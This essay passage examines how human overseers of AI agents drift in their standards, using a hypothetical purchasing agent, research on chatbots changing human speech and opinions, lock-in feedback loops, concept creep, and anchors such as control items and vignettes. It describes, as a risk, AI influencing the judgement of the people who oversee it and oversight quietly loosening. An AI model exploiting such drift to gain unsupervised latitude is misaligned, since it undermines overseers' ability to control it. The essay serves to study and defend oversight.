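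Unscripted speech is better evidence. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, collected 22.1 million words from conversational science and technology podcasts, half from before 2022 and half from after. They searched for 34 words that chatbots overuse and found 20, of which 14 had become more common and six less common. Together, the 20 words showed a moderate but statistically significant rise, while their near-synonyms showed no clear trend. Anderson and colleagues leave open whether AI caused the change or the language was already moving that way.

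In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) examined whether ChatGPT caused changes in how people speak. The current version of their study covers 737,083 hours of podcasts, up to April 2026, that software had classed as spontaneous conversation. They estimated how often podcasters would have said "delve" without ChatGPT by combining the frequencies of words that ChatGPT does not use unusually often and whose use had previously followed the same trend as "delve". They measured ChatGPT's influence as the difference between this estimate and the actual frequency.

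| Podcast category | Use of "delve" 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release | Use in the last six months of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 44% above the estimate | 15% below |
| Education | 32% above | 11% below |
| Business | 31% above | 30% below |
| Sample of all categories | 9% above | 35% below |

In sports podcasts, "delve" had become slightly less common even in the earlier period. Where it did catch on, its use peaked around mid-2024 and then collapsed. By then OpenAI had made a newer model free, and newspapers and social media had turned "delve" into a well-known sign of AI writing. Yakura and colleagues think speakers began to avoid the word, and OpenAI's later models also use it less. Other words that ChatGPT favoured, such as "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", have stayed more common. Of the 36 words ChatGPT favoured most, 28 rose in use after its release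 and 8 fell, though only 13 of the rises and 2 of the falls were statistically credible.

The decline of "delve" shows that people can reverse a drift once they know about it. This was possible because a single odd word is easy to notice and mock. People don't hear a colleague's threshold for approving a purchase, so they would be much less likely to notice and mock a shift in it.

Yakura and colleagues also tested whether one short conversation could change a person's vocabulary. In a picture-guessing game, 496 people talked to a chatbot that always used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". They then did unrelated puzzles for three minutes and described new pictures aloud, with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word in 58% of cases and the alternative in 23%. Only 15 had noticed anything about the chatbot's choice of words. The effect was about as large as earlier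 studies have found when two people talk to each other.

Science podcasters probably use chatbots themselves, so their speech does not show that AI has influenced people who don't. Yakura and colleagues simulated how influence might pass from speaker to speaker, with each speaker picking up words from its neighbours. A word spread much further when the source promoting it had many connections, as a chatbot does, and it reached speakers with no direct link to that source. The simulation shows how influence could travel, but its speakers followed rules that the researchers chose. The closest evidence from real people is that some participants in Glickman and Sharot's study shifted their judgements after only looking at an AI's pictures.

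AI can also influence a panel when members use it to help write their answers. Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, surveyed people from an online platform that supplies participants for academic studies, and 34% said they had used a language model to help answer open-ended questions. They also compared answers people wrote before ChatGPT with language models' answers to the same questions. The models' answers were more alike and more positive. A company that recruits its panel online and asks members to explain their scores may therefore be comparing its overseers partly with the output of language models.

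Comparing overseers with a panel looks like a better safeguard than it is when the two groups' answers become more similar. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, review earlier experiments in which people who used AI ended up with less varied opinions as a group. If the same thing happened to overseers and panel members, their scores would agree more, and an auditor would usually take that as a sign that both groups understood the task.

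Models trained on the output of other models tend to become less varied, and researchers had hoped that original human writing and speech would remain an independent reference. Yakura and colleagues argue that human language can no longer serve this purpose, because chatbots now influence it.

### Beliefs that return with interest

If AI changes people's judgement and developers then train AI on that judgement, a small drift could grow. Qiu and colleagues call the possible end result lock-in, in which one set of ideas or values becomes dominant and the alternatives fade or vanish. In their account, models learn beliefs from people and repeat them to users, who then hold those beliefs more firmly because they seem to come from an independent source. The firmer beliefs then go into the next round of training.

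In their mathematical model, one mistake is enough to produce this result. Suppose 100 people and an AI are estimating an unknown quantity. Each person keeps gathering evidence and tells the AI their current estimate. The AI combines the estimates and announces the result. Each person treats the announcement as independent evidence, although it is partly based on what they told the AI earlier. They use it to update their own estimate and report that to the AI, so the same evidence is counted again.

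Whether the echo dies out or takes over depends on trust. Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI gives to each person's estimate and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the AI's, where 1 means as much as to their own. For a group of N, made up of one AI and N − 1 people, the deciding quantity is

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

The weight of old evidence is multiplied by this factor every time it goes from the people to the AI and back. With 100 people and both trust weights at 0.11, the factor is 100 × 0.11 × 0.11 = 1.21, and after ten round trips the old evidence has almost seven times its proper weight. New evidence arrives only at a steady rate, so the old evidence outweighs it and the group becomes confident of whatever its early errors suggested. If both weights are 0.09, the factor is 0.81. After ten round trips the recirculated evidence has about an eighth of its original weight, and the group eventually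 reaches the right answer.

The factor grows with the number of people, so the condition looks easy to meet in a large population. But Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust tends to shrink as groups grow. For example, a poll of five million people may affect a reader less than a talk with five friends. Suppose the AI gave the 100 people together only the weight of one person. Then λ₁ would be 0.01 and the factor would equal λ₂, so the group would go wrong only if people trusted the AI more than themselves. The model therefore shows that both kinds of trust need to be measured, but nobody yet has good values for either.

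The model also assumes that there is a right answer, and there may not be one for how much freedom a purchasing agent should have. Even then, overseers could mistake their own opinions, repeated back to them by an AI, for independent support. RLHF makes this feedback loop short, because the overseers' ratings shape the next AI model and its behaviour then shapes their idea of what is normal. Qiu and colleagues note that current training methods treat human feedback as something the AI cannot influence.

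Simulations of this idea used 100 copies of a small language model, each playing a person with an opinion taken from an online debating forum. Each copy consulted an "authority" that only summarised the group's opinions. On all four topics, the opinions converged near one end of the scale. Language models playing people may be more suggestible than people, so the simulations illustrate the mechanism but do not test it.

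The test on real people used WildChat, a set of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over about a year. Qiu and colleagues measured how varied the users' messages about morality, politics and religion were. Variety fell during the year among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of the older GPT-3.5. They also examined three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model, reasoning that the effects of other influences would not change suddenly on those days. The trend in variety turned downwards at all three.

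When Qiu and colleagues followed the most active 1% of users individually, variety fell after updates on all six of their measures, but only two of the drops were statistically significant. They say they are not certain why the drops happened and call the evidence early-stage. What people type into a chatbot is also an imperfect measure of what they believe, because users who have learned what a new version does well may send it a narrower range of messages while their views stay as varied as before.

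*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader version of the argument. It argues that economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people to keep them going. Culture needed people to make it, pass it on and enjoy it, which limited the spread of customs that badly harmed their followers. As AI systems write more of what people read, choose more of what they see and more often keep them company, ideas could increasingly spread for reasons that have little to do with whether they are good for anyone. This could happen through many small conveniences, without anyone intending it. The paper gives reasons to expect such a change but does not measure one.

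### Pulling together or pulling apart

A feedback loop between people and chatbots can strengthen people's views without making them more alike. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues describe a loop in which a user's existing beliefs affect what they ask, the chatbot remembers earlier conversations and tends to agree, and the user grows more confident without having learned anything new. They distinguish cognitive drift, a change in beliefs, confidence or ways of interpreting things, from the behavioural drift that can follow, such as checking less or delegating more. They stress that neither kind of drift requires the chatbot to say anything false.

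If a chatbot mainly confirms what each user already thinks, a cautious overseer becomes more cautious and a relaxed one more relaxed. Qiu and colleagues worry mainly about the opposite, that a single model trained on everybody's preferences will draw everybody towards the same views. They argue that personalising the model would only replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. However, an organisation that relies on comparisons can see the disagreement that small chambers produce, whereas a large one can hide the drift.

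The number of competing models matters for the same reason. Yakura and colleagues could trace the influence of "delve" partly because millions of people used a single model, GPT-3.5, for about 18 months. People now use many models from several companies, and these need not favour the same words or opinions. Different influences would partly cancel out across a population. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that developers could decide which positions their models argue for. The models would then pull the public together if the companies agreed, and apart if they didn't. Competing models can also share habits. If models from several companies all wrote long, confident answers full of claims, they could change what people expect from an explanation, even if they argued for different policies.

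Some drifts happen for reasons other than chatbots' influence. In the podcasts Yakura and colleagues studied, "pandemic", "vaccine" and "mask" surged in 2020 and 2021 and then declined. "Prompt" rose after 2022 because people had started prompting chatbots and needed a word for it. Growing acceptance of purchasing agents might be more like the rise of "prompt" than the rise of "delve". People may accept the agents because they have found them useful, without any AI system having influenced their opinion of what is acceptable.

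### From words to values

Most society-wide evidence concerns word use, while most evidence about opinions comes from short experiments. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), for example, recorded the political views of 7,996 readers before and after they read short paragraphs, some of them written with AI assistance. This design can measure an immediate shift in many people's views, but not whether the shift lasts or reaches people who did not read the paragraphs.

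People often copy one another's vocabulary without noticing, and they have little reason to resist because using a new word doesn't commit them to anything. Moral standards are different because people defend them, give reasons for them and may feel ashamed to abandon them. Picking up "meticulous" from a chatbot does not make an overseer more willing to let an agent spend money unsupervised. Anderson and colleagues say their findings parallel the concern that AI could shape moral beliefs. That parallel is a reason to investigate the concern, but it doesn't show that AI has this effect.

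Changes in people's words and changes in their values may still be more closely linked than they look. Glickman and Sharot's participants changed their judgements without copying answers, and in Williams-Ceci's experiments attitudes shifted even among participants who accepted no suggestions. Yakura and colleagues ask whether more consequential associations and ways of thinking could spread unnoticed, as vocabulary does. Their experiment could not answer that, because it tested only nouns, verbs and adjectives with similar meanings.

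Nobody has yet shown that AI caused a long-term shift in a whole population's moral standards, or in how much independence people think AI agents should have. Repeated surveys could detect a change in attitudes, but attributing it to AI would also require an estimate of what people would have thought without AI. Yakura and colleagues could make that estimate for the word "delve" because ChatGPT was released on a known date and did not strongly favour or avoid thousands of other words, which could serve as a comparison. People now encounter AI in many forms and from many companies, and they discuss almost every moral question with it, so researchers would struggle to find unaffected questions to compare.

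## Why old records do not interpret themselves

The raw numbers in a snapshot still show a drift that everyone shares. But someone has to interpret the purchasing team's first-year score of 30, and they can misread it even if nobody has altered it.

Interpretive drift is a change in how people read a text or record that has itself stayed the same. The phrase comes from Luhrmann's *Persuasions of the Witch's Craft* (1989), an anthropological study of how well-educated Londoners came to practise ritual magic. According to *Do Ideas Create Realities?*, a review of the book in The American Conservative, Luhrmann used the phrase more broadly, for the way people stumble into a new way of living and then work out beliefs to justify it.

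### One rule, read five years apart

Suppose the company also wrote a rule in the first year that its purchasing agent must not take "significant actions without approval". Nobody has edited the rule since. In the fifth year an auditor asks whether the team still follows it, and the overseers sincerely answer yes.

The words in an old record may have changed meaning. In the first year of the company's rule that significant actions need human approval, overseers called an action significant if it committed the company to anything, such as an order or a promise to a supplier. In the third year the company bought a dashboard that labels any payment over £5,000 "significant", and staff adopted that meaning. Recruits now read the rule that way and have no reason to suspect it ever meant anything else. "Action" and "approval" can shift too. An action used to be a single order, but may now be a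 plan with forty steps that appears on the overseer's screen as one item. Approval used to mean that a buyer read and signed the order, but may now mean a click that releases fifty orders. The agent could end up doing nearly everything unsupervised without any change to the wording of the rule.

The words may also have kept their meaning while readers came to weigh things differently. Suppose that in both years the overseers define a significant action as one that could do real damage if it went wrong. In the first year they think switching to a cheaper supplier fits this description, and in the fifth they don't. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) distinguishes a concept, which is a general idea that people can share, such as justice, from a conception, which is a particular interpretation of it, on which they may disagree. The dashboard attached a new concept to an old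 word, whereas the overseers who stopped worrying about suppliers kept the concept and changed their conception. An auditor can roughly tell these two changes apart by asking people to define "significant" and then to sort a set of actions. A glossary would correct the recruits but not the overseers, who already agree with it.

Readers may also see the difference between old and current practice and explain it away. An overseer finds in the old files that every change of supplier needed a signature, understands what that meant, and decides that the company used to be overcautious. The overseer might say that the company has thought the matter through since then, that the agent has become more reliable, or that people in the first year had never worked with an agent and didn't know what to expect. Any of these may be true. The company can check the agent's reliability against its error records,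 but it is harder to establish what the first overseers would have decided if they had known more. The claim that the company has thought the matter through is the hardest to test, because the overseers judge it by the later standard. If the scores had fallen from 55 to 30, they might have said that experience had taught them to be careful.

Luhrmann's wider sense of the phrase suggests looking at the order of events. Suppose overseers began approving supplier changes with little scrutiny in March because the queue was long, and the memo explaining why such changes are not significant dates from June. The memo did not cause the change. Its reasons may still be good, but the company has less basis for thinking they changed its standard. Luhrmann was herself drawn to a new practice. She began as a sceptic, came to find tarot cards astonishingly apt, and rejected a magical view of the world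 largely because she would have lost her credibility and her career by adopting it. Overseers seldom face such losses for getting used to an agent's habits.

### How words for harm have widened

Psychologists have studied how words close to those that overseers use change meaning. Haslam (2016) argued in *Concept Creep* that psychology's concepts of harm had expanded horizontally, to new kinds of things, and vertically, to milder ones. In the 1970s, for example, researchers used "bullying" for aggression among children that was intentional, repeated and aimed at someone less powerful. The word later spread horizontally to adults at work and to messages online, and vertically to acts that were unintentional or happened only once.

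Haslam suggested several possible causes, including a growing cultural concern with risk and vulnerability. Another was that as violence and adversity declined in the West, people began to apply the old words to less extreme cases. The students who called more dots blue as blue dots became rare did much the same. He thought the effects were mixed, because broader concepts help people recognise suffering that others had ignored but may also make them oversensitive to minor harms. *Victimhood Culture*, an article about his paper in the magazine *Reason*, flatly calls the change decline in its headline. Readers can agree that a word has changed and still disagree about what the change means.

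*Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* (Haslam, Tse and De Deyne, 2021) describes research on about 800,000 abstracts of psychology articles from 1970 to 2018. "Bullying", "trauma" and "prejudice" appeared more often over the period, and some concepts became broader. Authors came to associate "addiction" less with substances and more with behaviour such as gaming. Other researchers measured how broadly individuals define such words today and found no difference by age. If older people had kept the narrower meanings of their youth, they should have defined the words more narrowly. Old and young may have broadened their concepts together, which a comparison between people would miss. The evidence does not prove this, because the research on abstracts measures how academics write, while the other research measures how individuals classify examples.

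The same review cites a meta-analysis that goes against the general pattern. It covered studies that diagnosed the same people under successive editions of the DSM, the manual that American psychiatrists use to define mental disorders. Because the patients were the same, any difference had to come from the criteria. The meta-analysis found no general loosening of the criteria between 1980 and 2013, although some disorders, such as autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, had expanded. A company that had rewritten its rule could copy this design by applying both versions to the same actions, but the design doesn't work when the rule is unedited and only its readers have changed. Haslam and his colleagues add that psychiatry may have expanded mostly by inventing new disorders. Rejudging old cases would miss a similar expansion in the agent's work, because the first-year files contain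 no forty-step plans.

### What "safety" means in AI

Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, apply Haslam's idea to the word "safe", which matters directly to oversight. They take their baseline definition from safety science, the engineering discipline behind standards for cars and industrial control systems. Under that definition, a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment.

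Fearnley and Habli find that "safety" has spread horizontally, to systemic injustice and to existential risk, such as an uncontrollable superintelligence. A discussion paper for the British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit, for example, included bias and disruption to labour markets. They find that the term has also spread vertically, to milder harms to health. Safety engineers were mostly concerned with injury, death and severe psychological damage, while researchers now propose that safety tests for chatbots should cover users' emotional wellbeing. Fearnley and Habli think that changes in the technology drove much of this. A chatbot, unlike a nuclear power station, can draw someone into a conversation that leaves them more anxious.

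They list benefits and drawbacks of the change but decline to say whether it is progress or regress. A broader concept of safety encourages people to look for more of the ways a system can do harm, and to state which harms they mean. It can also give the field too much to cover. After the summit, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to cover "Pretty much all values under the sun". And if people stop distinguishing safety from other good qualities, developers can present a general improvement in a model's abilities as an improvement in its safety.

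Fearnley and Habli support their account with quotations from research papers and policy documents, which show that people use the broad senses but not how common each sense was in any given year. Their account also depends heavily on their choice of baseline. They acknowledge that they are partly comparing safety in general with safety in AI, as well as earlier usage with later. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) starts instead from the mid-2000s, when discussion of AI safety was largely about a hypothetical superintelligence. By that baseline, existential risk is part of the original meaning, and harms such as disinformation are additions. In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), Harding and Kirk-Giannini object that researchers increasingly narrow the field to catastrophic risks from future systems, and they defend the simple idea that it covers any effort to reduce harm from AI. *Safety Co-Option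 and Compromised National Security* (2025) compares the AI usage with that of safety-critical fields such as defence and treats the difference as a damaging revision.

Someone auditing the purchasing rule would face a similar choice. The manager who drafted it, the overseers who first applied it and the supplier of the dashboard may each have meant something different by "significant", and the amount of drift the auditor finds depends on whose meaning they start from.

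Haslam's theory doesn't predict whether the meaning of "significant" will widen or narrow. Concepts of harm have mostly widened, which makes people object to more. If "significant" narrows, the agent needs approval for fewer actions. Both changes can happen in one company, where staff might worry more about the tone of an agent's emails while letting it sign larger contracts.

### Several copies of the same newspaper

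Auditors who doubt one reader's interpretation usually ask another reader, or ask the first one to remember. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein gave an example of why this can fail. Someone is unsure when a train leaves and checks by picturing a page of the timetable. The picture helps only if it is accurate, and the person cannot test it. Wittgenstein compared this to buying several copies of the morning paper to check that its reports were true. Hauptli's *Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations* quotes the principle behind the comparison, that "justification consists in appealing to something independent".

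The example shows that agreement between copies is no evidence of truth when they all come from one source. If the newspaper's report of a fire is false, a thousand copies will repeat the error. Ten overseers who learned the word "significant" from the same dashboard will agree in the same way. Copies are still useful for checking what the newspaper printed, because a reader with several can discover that one has a smudged figure or a missing page. Similarly, copies of the rule in different offices can show that nobody has tampered with the wording. A second newspaper with its own reporters would be more useful for checking whether the report is true, because they could contradict it based on what they learned about the fire.

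The example also doesn't show that the old meaning is lost. Wittgenstein was attacking the idea of a private language, whose words refer to sensations that only the speaker can know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* explains that such a speaker could not distinguish using a word correctly from merely seeming to. A diary in secret code would not be private in this sense, because somebody else could in principle decipher it. The first-year meaning of "significant" is closer to the coded diary, because the overseers used the word with one another and left approvals and refusals that anyone can study. Today's team goes wrong only if it relies only on its own sense of the word, because then whatever seems significant to the team will count as significant.

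Wittgenstein's other example is the metal bar in Paris that once defined the metre. He wrote that one can say neither that this bar is one metre long nor that it is not. If "one metre" means "as long as that bar", anyone who calls the bar a metre long is saying only that it is as long as itself. In *The weight of Wittgenstein's standard metre*, Müller (2023) considers what would follow if people took this definition literally. Suppose the bar fell off a table, bent and became 0.1% shorter. By definition it would still be one metre long, so everything else must have grown. London would be further from New York, and a 2-metre pipe in a hardware shop would be longer than 2 metres.

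A team that defines "significant" by its own present judgement won't notice when its threshold shifts. It will report that changing suppliers has become a minor matter, when in fact the team has become more permissive.

Müller argues that Wittgenstein never endorsed the claim about the bar and used it only to illustrate a point about names. He also argues that metrologists never worked this way. They made copies from the start, and by comparing them with the bar adopted in 1889, they found that it had shrunk by 0.5 micrometres. That would be impossible if the bar were always a metre long by definition. So copies can reveal that a standard has changed on its own, but not that it has changed along with them, like the kilogram in its vault. The bent bar is an absurd example because measurements of pipes, cars and the speed of sound would all contradict it. The purchasing team has far fewer things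 around it that would remain unchanged.

### Reasons and worked cases

If overseers record only a score of 30, later readers have to guess the reasons for it. The company could ask overseers to write down their reasons with each score and keep a file of worked cases. Safety engineers already do something similar when they write a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Fearnley and Habli trace the practice to the British nuclear industry more than sixty years ago.

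Suppose two first-year overseers both gave a score of 30 to letting the agent change suppliers by itself. Anna wrote that the agent got the delivery date wrong in one order out of twenty. Ben wrote that a person should decide whom the company does business with. If the agent now gets one date in a thousand wrong, Anna's reason has largely gone, and a higher score may be what she would give by her own standard. Ben's objection wasn't about accuracy, so to justify a score of 55 against his note, the present team has to say that it no longer thinks a person should decide. The team may be right, but the company can now see that its standard has changed and that the agent's better record is not the reason.

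Written reasons therefore help most when readers are explaining a difference away, because they turn some of the explanations into claims that somebody can check. They help less when a word's meaning changes. For example, Ben's "decide" may come to include clicking on a batch of fifty. Worked cases fix the meaning of words better, but people have to see which features of a case matter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wittgenstein held that rules of language depend on people reacting alike. Adults can teach most children by pointing because children look where the adult points, while cats react in all sorts of ways. A first-year reader of the supplier case might notice that nobody had vetted the new firm, while a fifth-year reader might notice that the agent saved £200. Worked cases assume that everyone takes a description in the same way, as do the anchoring vignettes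 that survey researchers use.

### Documents of the period

Lawyers have long argued about how to read old rules. Originalists, who are especially influential in the United States, hold that the words of a constitution keep the meaning they had when people adopted it. They think judges should recover that meaning from dictionaries, newspapers, speeches and laws of the time. The company could similarly look for the original meaning of its rule in its first-year emails, training slides and approval log. If the log shows that overseers routinely sent £40 software subscriptions for approval, then "significant" did not mean "over £5,000".

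This method handles changes in a word's meaning better than changes in what people judge it to cover. The Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids "cruel and unusual punishments". The Congress that proposed it in 1789 passed a law the following year that punished some thefts with up to 39 lashes. "Cruel" may mean much the same today, but most Americans now apply it to flogging. Documents can establish what the word meant and which punishments people then accepted. They can't settle whether the amendment preserves that meaning or that set of accepted punishments, and originalists disagree about this. The company would likewise have to decide whether its rule preserves a general idea of significance or the list of actions that overseers used to send for approval.

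The main objection to the method is that people in the present have to interpret the old documents. They choose which documents to consult and whose understanding counts, and the evidence is often mixed enough to support more than one answer. In *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), the US Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that the Constitution protects an individual's right to keep a gun at home for self-defence. Justice Scalia, for the majority, and Justice Stevens, in dissent, both relied heavily on eighteenth-century sources and reached opposite conclusions. Even with a language model trained only on text from the period, someone today would have to choose the text and judge the answers.

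Philosophers have had the same trouble with Wittgenstein's passages on private language. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, much of the disagreement arose because commentators read their own assumptions into the text without noticing, and many preferred to discuss one another's more accessible accounts of it. Overseers who know the purchasing rule only from a training slide are also relying on someone else's account. The encyclopedia's test of a good reading is whether it accounts for all the remarks, in their order and context. A company could test its reading of "significant" in a similar way. A reading that implies half of the approvals in the first-year log were pointless is probably wrong, even if one convenient email supports it.

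Following the old words literally is also risky. A French law of 1805 named the metre bar as the sole standard of length, but as Müller points out, it would have been nonsensical to let a bent bar change every distance in the country. He argues that people have to interpret laws according to their purpose. An overseer who reads the purchasing rule this way can apply it sensibly to plans with forty steps, which the first-year staff never imagined. But the overseer also has to say what the rule was for, and that interpretation can drift too.

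### Explaining a difference without its date

To explain away a difference between two judgements, people usually need to know which came first. An overseer can't attribute a score of 30 to the nervousness of people new to agents without knowing that it is the older score. So the company could show people two judgements of the same case, with the reasons but without the dates, and ask them to explain the difference and say which judgement is better. They would then have to argue from the case itself rather than from when it was judged.

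A stronger version would test the effect of the dates directly. The company could recruit 40 people and tell 20 of them, correctly, that the score rose from 30 to 55. It would tell the other 20 that the score fell from 55 to 30, and explain the deception afterwards. If 16 of the first 20 say that the company learned from experience, and 15 of the others say so too, most people in both groups are calling whichever score came later an improvement. Their explanations would be very weak evidence that the real rise was progress. If nearly everyone in both groups prefers 55 and gives similar reasons, the dates have not affected their judgment.

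They could all still be wrong. The people explaining live in the fifth year and may prefer 55 because it is close to what they would have said. Hiding the dates prevents them from favouring a judgement because it is recent, but they still apply a recent standard to it.

Leaving out the dates also removes information people need to assess the scores fairly. If the agent did become more reliable, they need its error rate at the time of each judgement, but the error rates may reveal which judgement is older. The wording of a note can also reveal its age, for example if it mentions software that the company has since replaced. An editor could rewrite the old notes in current language, but would then have to decide what the first-year overseers meant by "significant".

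## Anchors made from stored human judgement

To check today's standard against something outside it, a company needs an anchor, a reference that stays where it is while the people it checks move. The obvious material is human judgement that somebody stored before most of the drift took place. Four tests help to show whether a particular store will serve:

- Isolation: whatever moved the overseers could not have moved the anchor as well.
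- Legibility: someone can read the anchor without relying on the judgement that may have drifted.
- Relevance: the anchor bears on what overseers actually decide.
- Custody: the people it checks cannot quietly revise it.

A reference that anyone can read without judgement usually records something other than judgement. A fish weight in an old survey logbook, for example, meets the criteria of isolation, legibility and custody, but is irrelevant to how much money an agent may spend. The purchasing team's first-year score of 30 is directly relevant, and later events could not alter it, but present-day readers have to decide what it meant.

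### Control items

A control item is an unchanged case that people judge again at intervals, so that a change in its score suggests that the judges have changed. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, used one to check whether tuning an AI system to scientists' ratings had improved the research ideas it generated, as judged by scientists.

In two surveys, a median of 23 days apart, 63 researchers at Duke University each rated six AI-generated ideas and one human-written idea. They scored each idea on eight scales, such as originality and clarity, and on overall quality from 0 to 10. The human idea came from a recent paper close to the participant's own field, and the team rewrote it in the same format as the AI ideas. Each participant saw the same human idea in both surveys, and nobody told them that an idea would be repeated.

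Between the surveys, the team fitted an automatic evaluator to the first round of ratings and used it to choose each person's next six ideas from the same pool of 100. The AI ideas in the second survey scored 0.29 points higher for overall quality than those in the first, which would count as an improvement in an ordinary evaluation. But the human idea, which had not changed, scored 0.44 points higher.

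To correct for this, Zhang and colleagues subtracted each person's change on the repeated idea from that person's change on the AI ideas. For example, someone might give the AI ideas an average of 5 in the first survey and 5.5 in the second, but raise the repeated idea from 6 to 7. The corrected change is 0.5 − 1, or −0.5. Across all 63 people the corrected change averaged −0.16, so the gain disappeared. When the team left out the AI ideas that appeared in both surveys, the correction reduced a raw gain of 0.57 to 0.12.

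The evidence for the drift is weak. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.44-point rise ran from −0.12 to 1.01, so the rise could be due to chance, and it was statistically significant only under some ways of excluding outliers. The interval for the corrected change ran from −0.77 to 0.45, which includes the original gain of 0.29. The study therefore shows that the apparent improvement lacked support, but not that the ideas had failed to improve.

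The correction also assumes that all items drift alike, so that a person's change on one repeated idea can represent the change in how they judged the other six. Some results fit this assumption. Control ideas with high scores did not shift differently from those with low scores, and the importance people gave to each of the eight scales did not change significantly. It seems more likely that people became more lenient overall than that their priorities changed.

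Other results count against it. On average, 2.78 of each person's six AI ideas appeared in both surveys, which made them accidental control items. If ratings rose by 0.29 for all the AI ideas and by 0.57 for the ones that differed, ratings of the repeated ones can hardly have risen. This calculation is rough, because the overlap may have varied from person to person, but it suggests that people rated the repeated AI ideas much as before while rating the repeated human idea higher. In a separate group of 24 people who rated the same seven ideas twice, scores rose by only 0.13, which was also too small to distinguish from zero.

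The study also did not show that AI caused the shift. Everyone read AI ideas in both surveys, so there was no unexposed comparison group. The order of the ideas, the number of days between surveys and the participants' seniority did not explain the variation. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people may have grown used to the scales, or that their reading between the surveys may have changed their views. A run of AI ideas may also have changed the baseline against which people judged the human one, they suggest. This last explanation is plausible because the human ideas scored well above the AI ideas in both surveys.

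Control items would still be useful to the purchasing company. Like other snapshots, they let the company see a shared drift, and people judge them on the same scale they use for real decisions.

Most of the items should be ones on which reasonable overseers disagree, because the shift in Levari's experiments showed in the ambiguous cases. An agent that deletes the payroll records would probably score 0 every year, so a company that used only this case would find no drift, even if its overseers had begun to approve suppliers that nobody had vetted.

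A company also needs more than one control item per person. The 63 researchers had one each, and their average change had a margin of error of about 0.56 points. Four items each could at best halve that to 0.28, which would be small enough to distinguish a rise of 0.44 points from chance. Zhang and colleagues used only one because the survey already took 20 to 30 minutes.

The weak point of these anchors is who controls the stored items. Over five years, some items will mention software or suppliers that no longer exist, and a manager will reasonably want to replace them. But items whose old scores now look absurd will also seem out of date, and these items show the most drift. An outside auditor could hold the items and decide which to retire without seeing how their scores have changed.

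### Fixed descriptions in surveys

Survey researchers use fixed cases to account for differences in how people use the same scale. Gary King and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese respondents reported more say than the Mexicans, who had recently voted out a party that had governed for seven decades.

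The same people also rated short descriptions of invented characters, which the researchers call anchoring vignettes. One character, Moses, lacks clean drinking water, cannot vote, feels that nobody in the government cares about the problem and suffers in silence. About 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below his. When King and colleagues ranked each person's answer against that person's ratings of the vignettes, the Mexican respondents ranked higher than the Chinese respondents.

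The method replaces a raw score with a position, such as "above Moses but below the next character". Applied to the purchasing agent, with invented scores for how acceptable each kind of conduct is, it might look like this:

| Conduct that overseers rate | First year | Fifth year |
|---|---|---|
| Vignette: an agent reorders the usual paper without asking | 70 | 85 |
| Vignette: an agent switches to a cheaper supplier without asking | 40 | 60 |
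| Vignette: an agent signs a two-year contract without asking | 20 | 35 |
| The company's own agent over the past month | 50 | 70 |

The agent's score rose by 20 points, but in both years it was between the scores for the supplier vignette and the paper vignette. The rise therefore probably comes from a change in how the overseers score, not from better conduct.

King and colleagues treated differences in how people use a scale as a nuisance to remove. The company is looking for those differences, because an overseer with a more generous scale approves more. If it reported only the agent's position among the vignettes, it would correctly conclude that the agent had not changed but miss that its overseers had. It also needs to report how far the vignettes' scores have moved, which here is 15 to 20 points.

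The method assumes that everyone understands a vignette as describing the same situation, and that people rate the vignettes by the same standard as the real case. Bago d'Uva and colleagues (2011) tested both assumptions in *Slipping Anchor?*, using data on the health of older people in England that included objective measurements. The data contradicted the first assumption for mobility and cognitive functioning, and cast doubt on the second.

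Both could fail for overseers. If they come to read a vignette's wording differently, it no longer describes the same conduct to them, even though the text is unchanged. Overseers may also forgive the agent they work with every day for something they would object to in an invented one. The agent's position among the vignettes would then rise even though its conduct had stayed the same. If the agent scores above the highest vignette, the vignettes can't measure how far above it is. To avoid this, whoever writes the vignettes in the first year has to guess how capable agents will be in the fifth.

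### Archives and models that stop at a date

A company can use control items and vignettes only if somebody wrote them and collected the first scores in time. Otherwise it has to rely on whatever people happened to write down, like the old fishing stories that Pauly wanted his colleagues to take seriously. Such an archive also contains no judgements on questions that nobody asked at the time.

In *Large Language Models based on historical text could offer informative tools*, Varnum, Baumard and colleagues (2024) proposed that psychologists could train language models on the writings of past societies and then give them modern surveys and experiments. Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s* quotes their view that the answers could "in principle" reflect how people in those societies thought. In Scientific American's *Could AI Ghosts of Ancient Civilizations Help Us Connect with Bygone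 Cultures?*, Varnum cited research that ran 70 large survey experiments on simulated modern participants, whose results correlated at about 0.9 with those of real people. He knew of nobody who had yet tried this with a historical model.

Asking an ordinary chatbot to answer as if it were 1930 is not enough. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth point out in *History LLMs* that a model trained on modern text cannot forget what came later, whatever the prompt. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) found in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* that a modern model did not write convincing period prose even when shown examples. After further training on period text, an automated judge could no longer tell the model's prose from authentic writing, but human readers still could.

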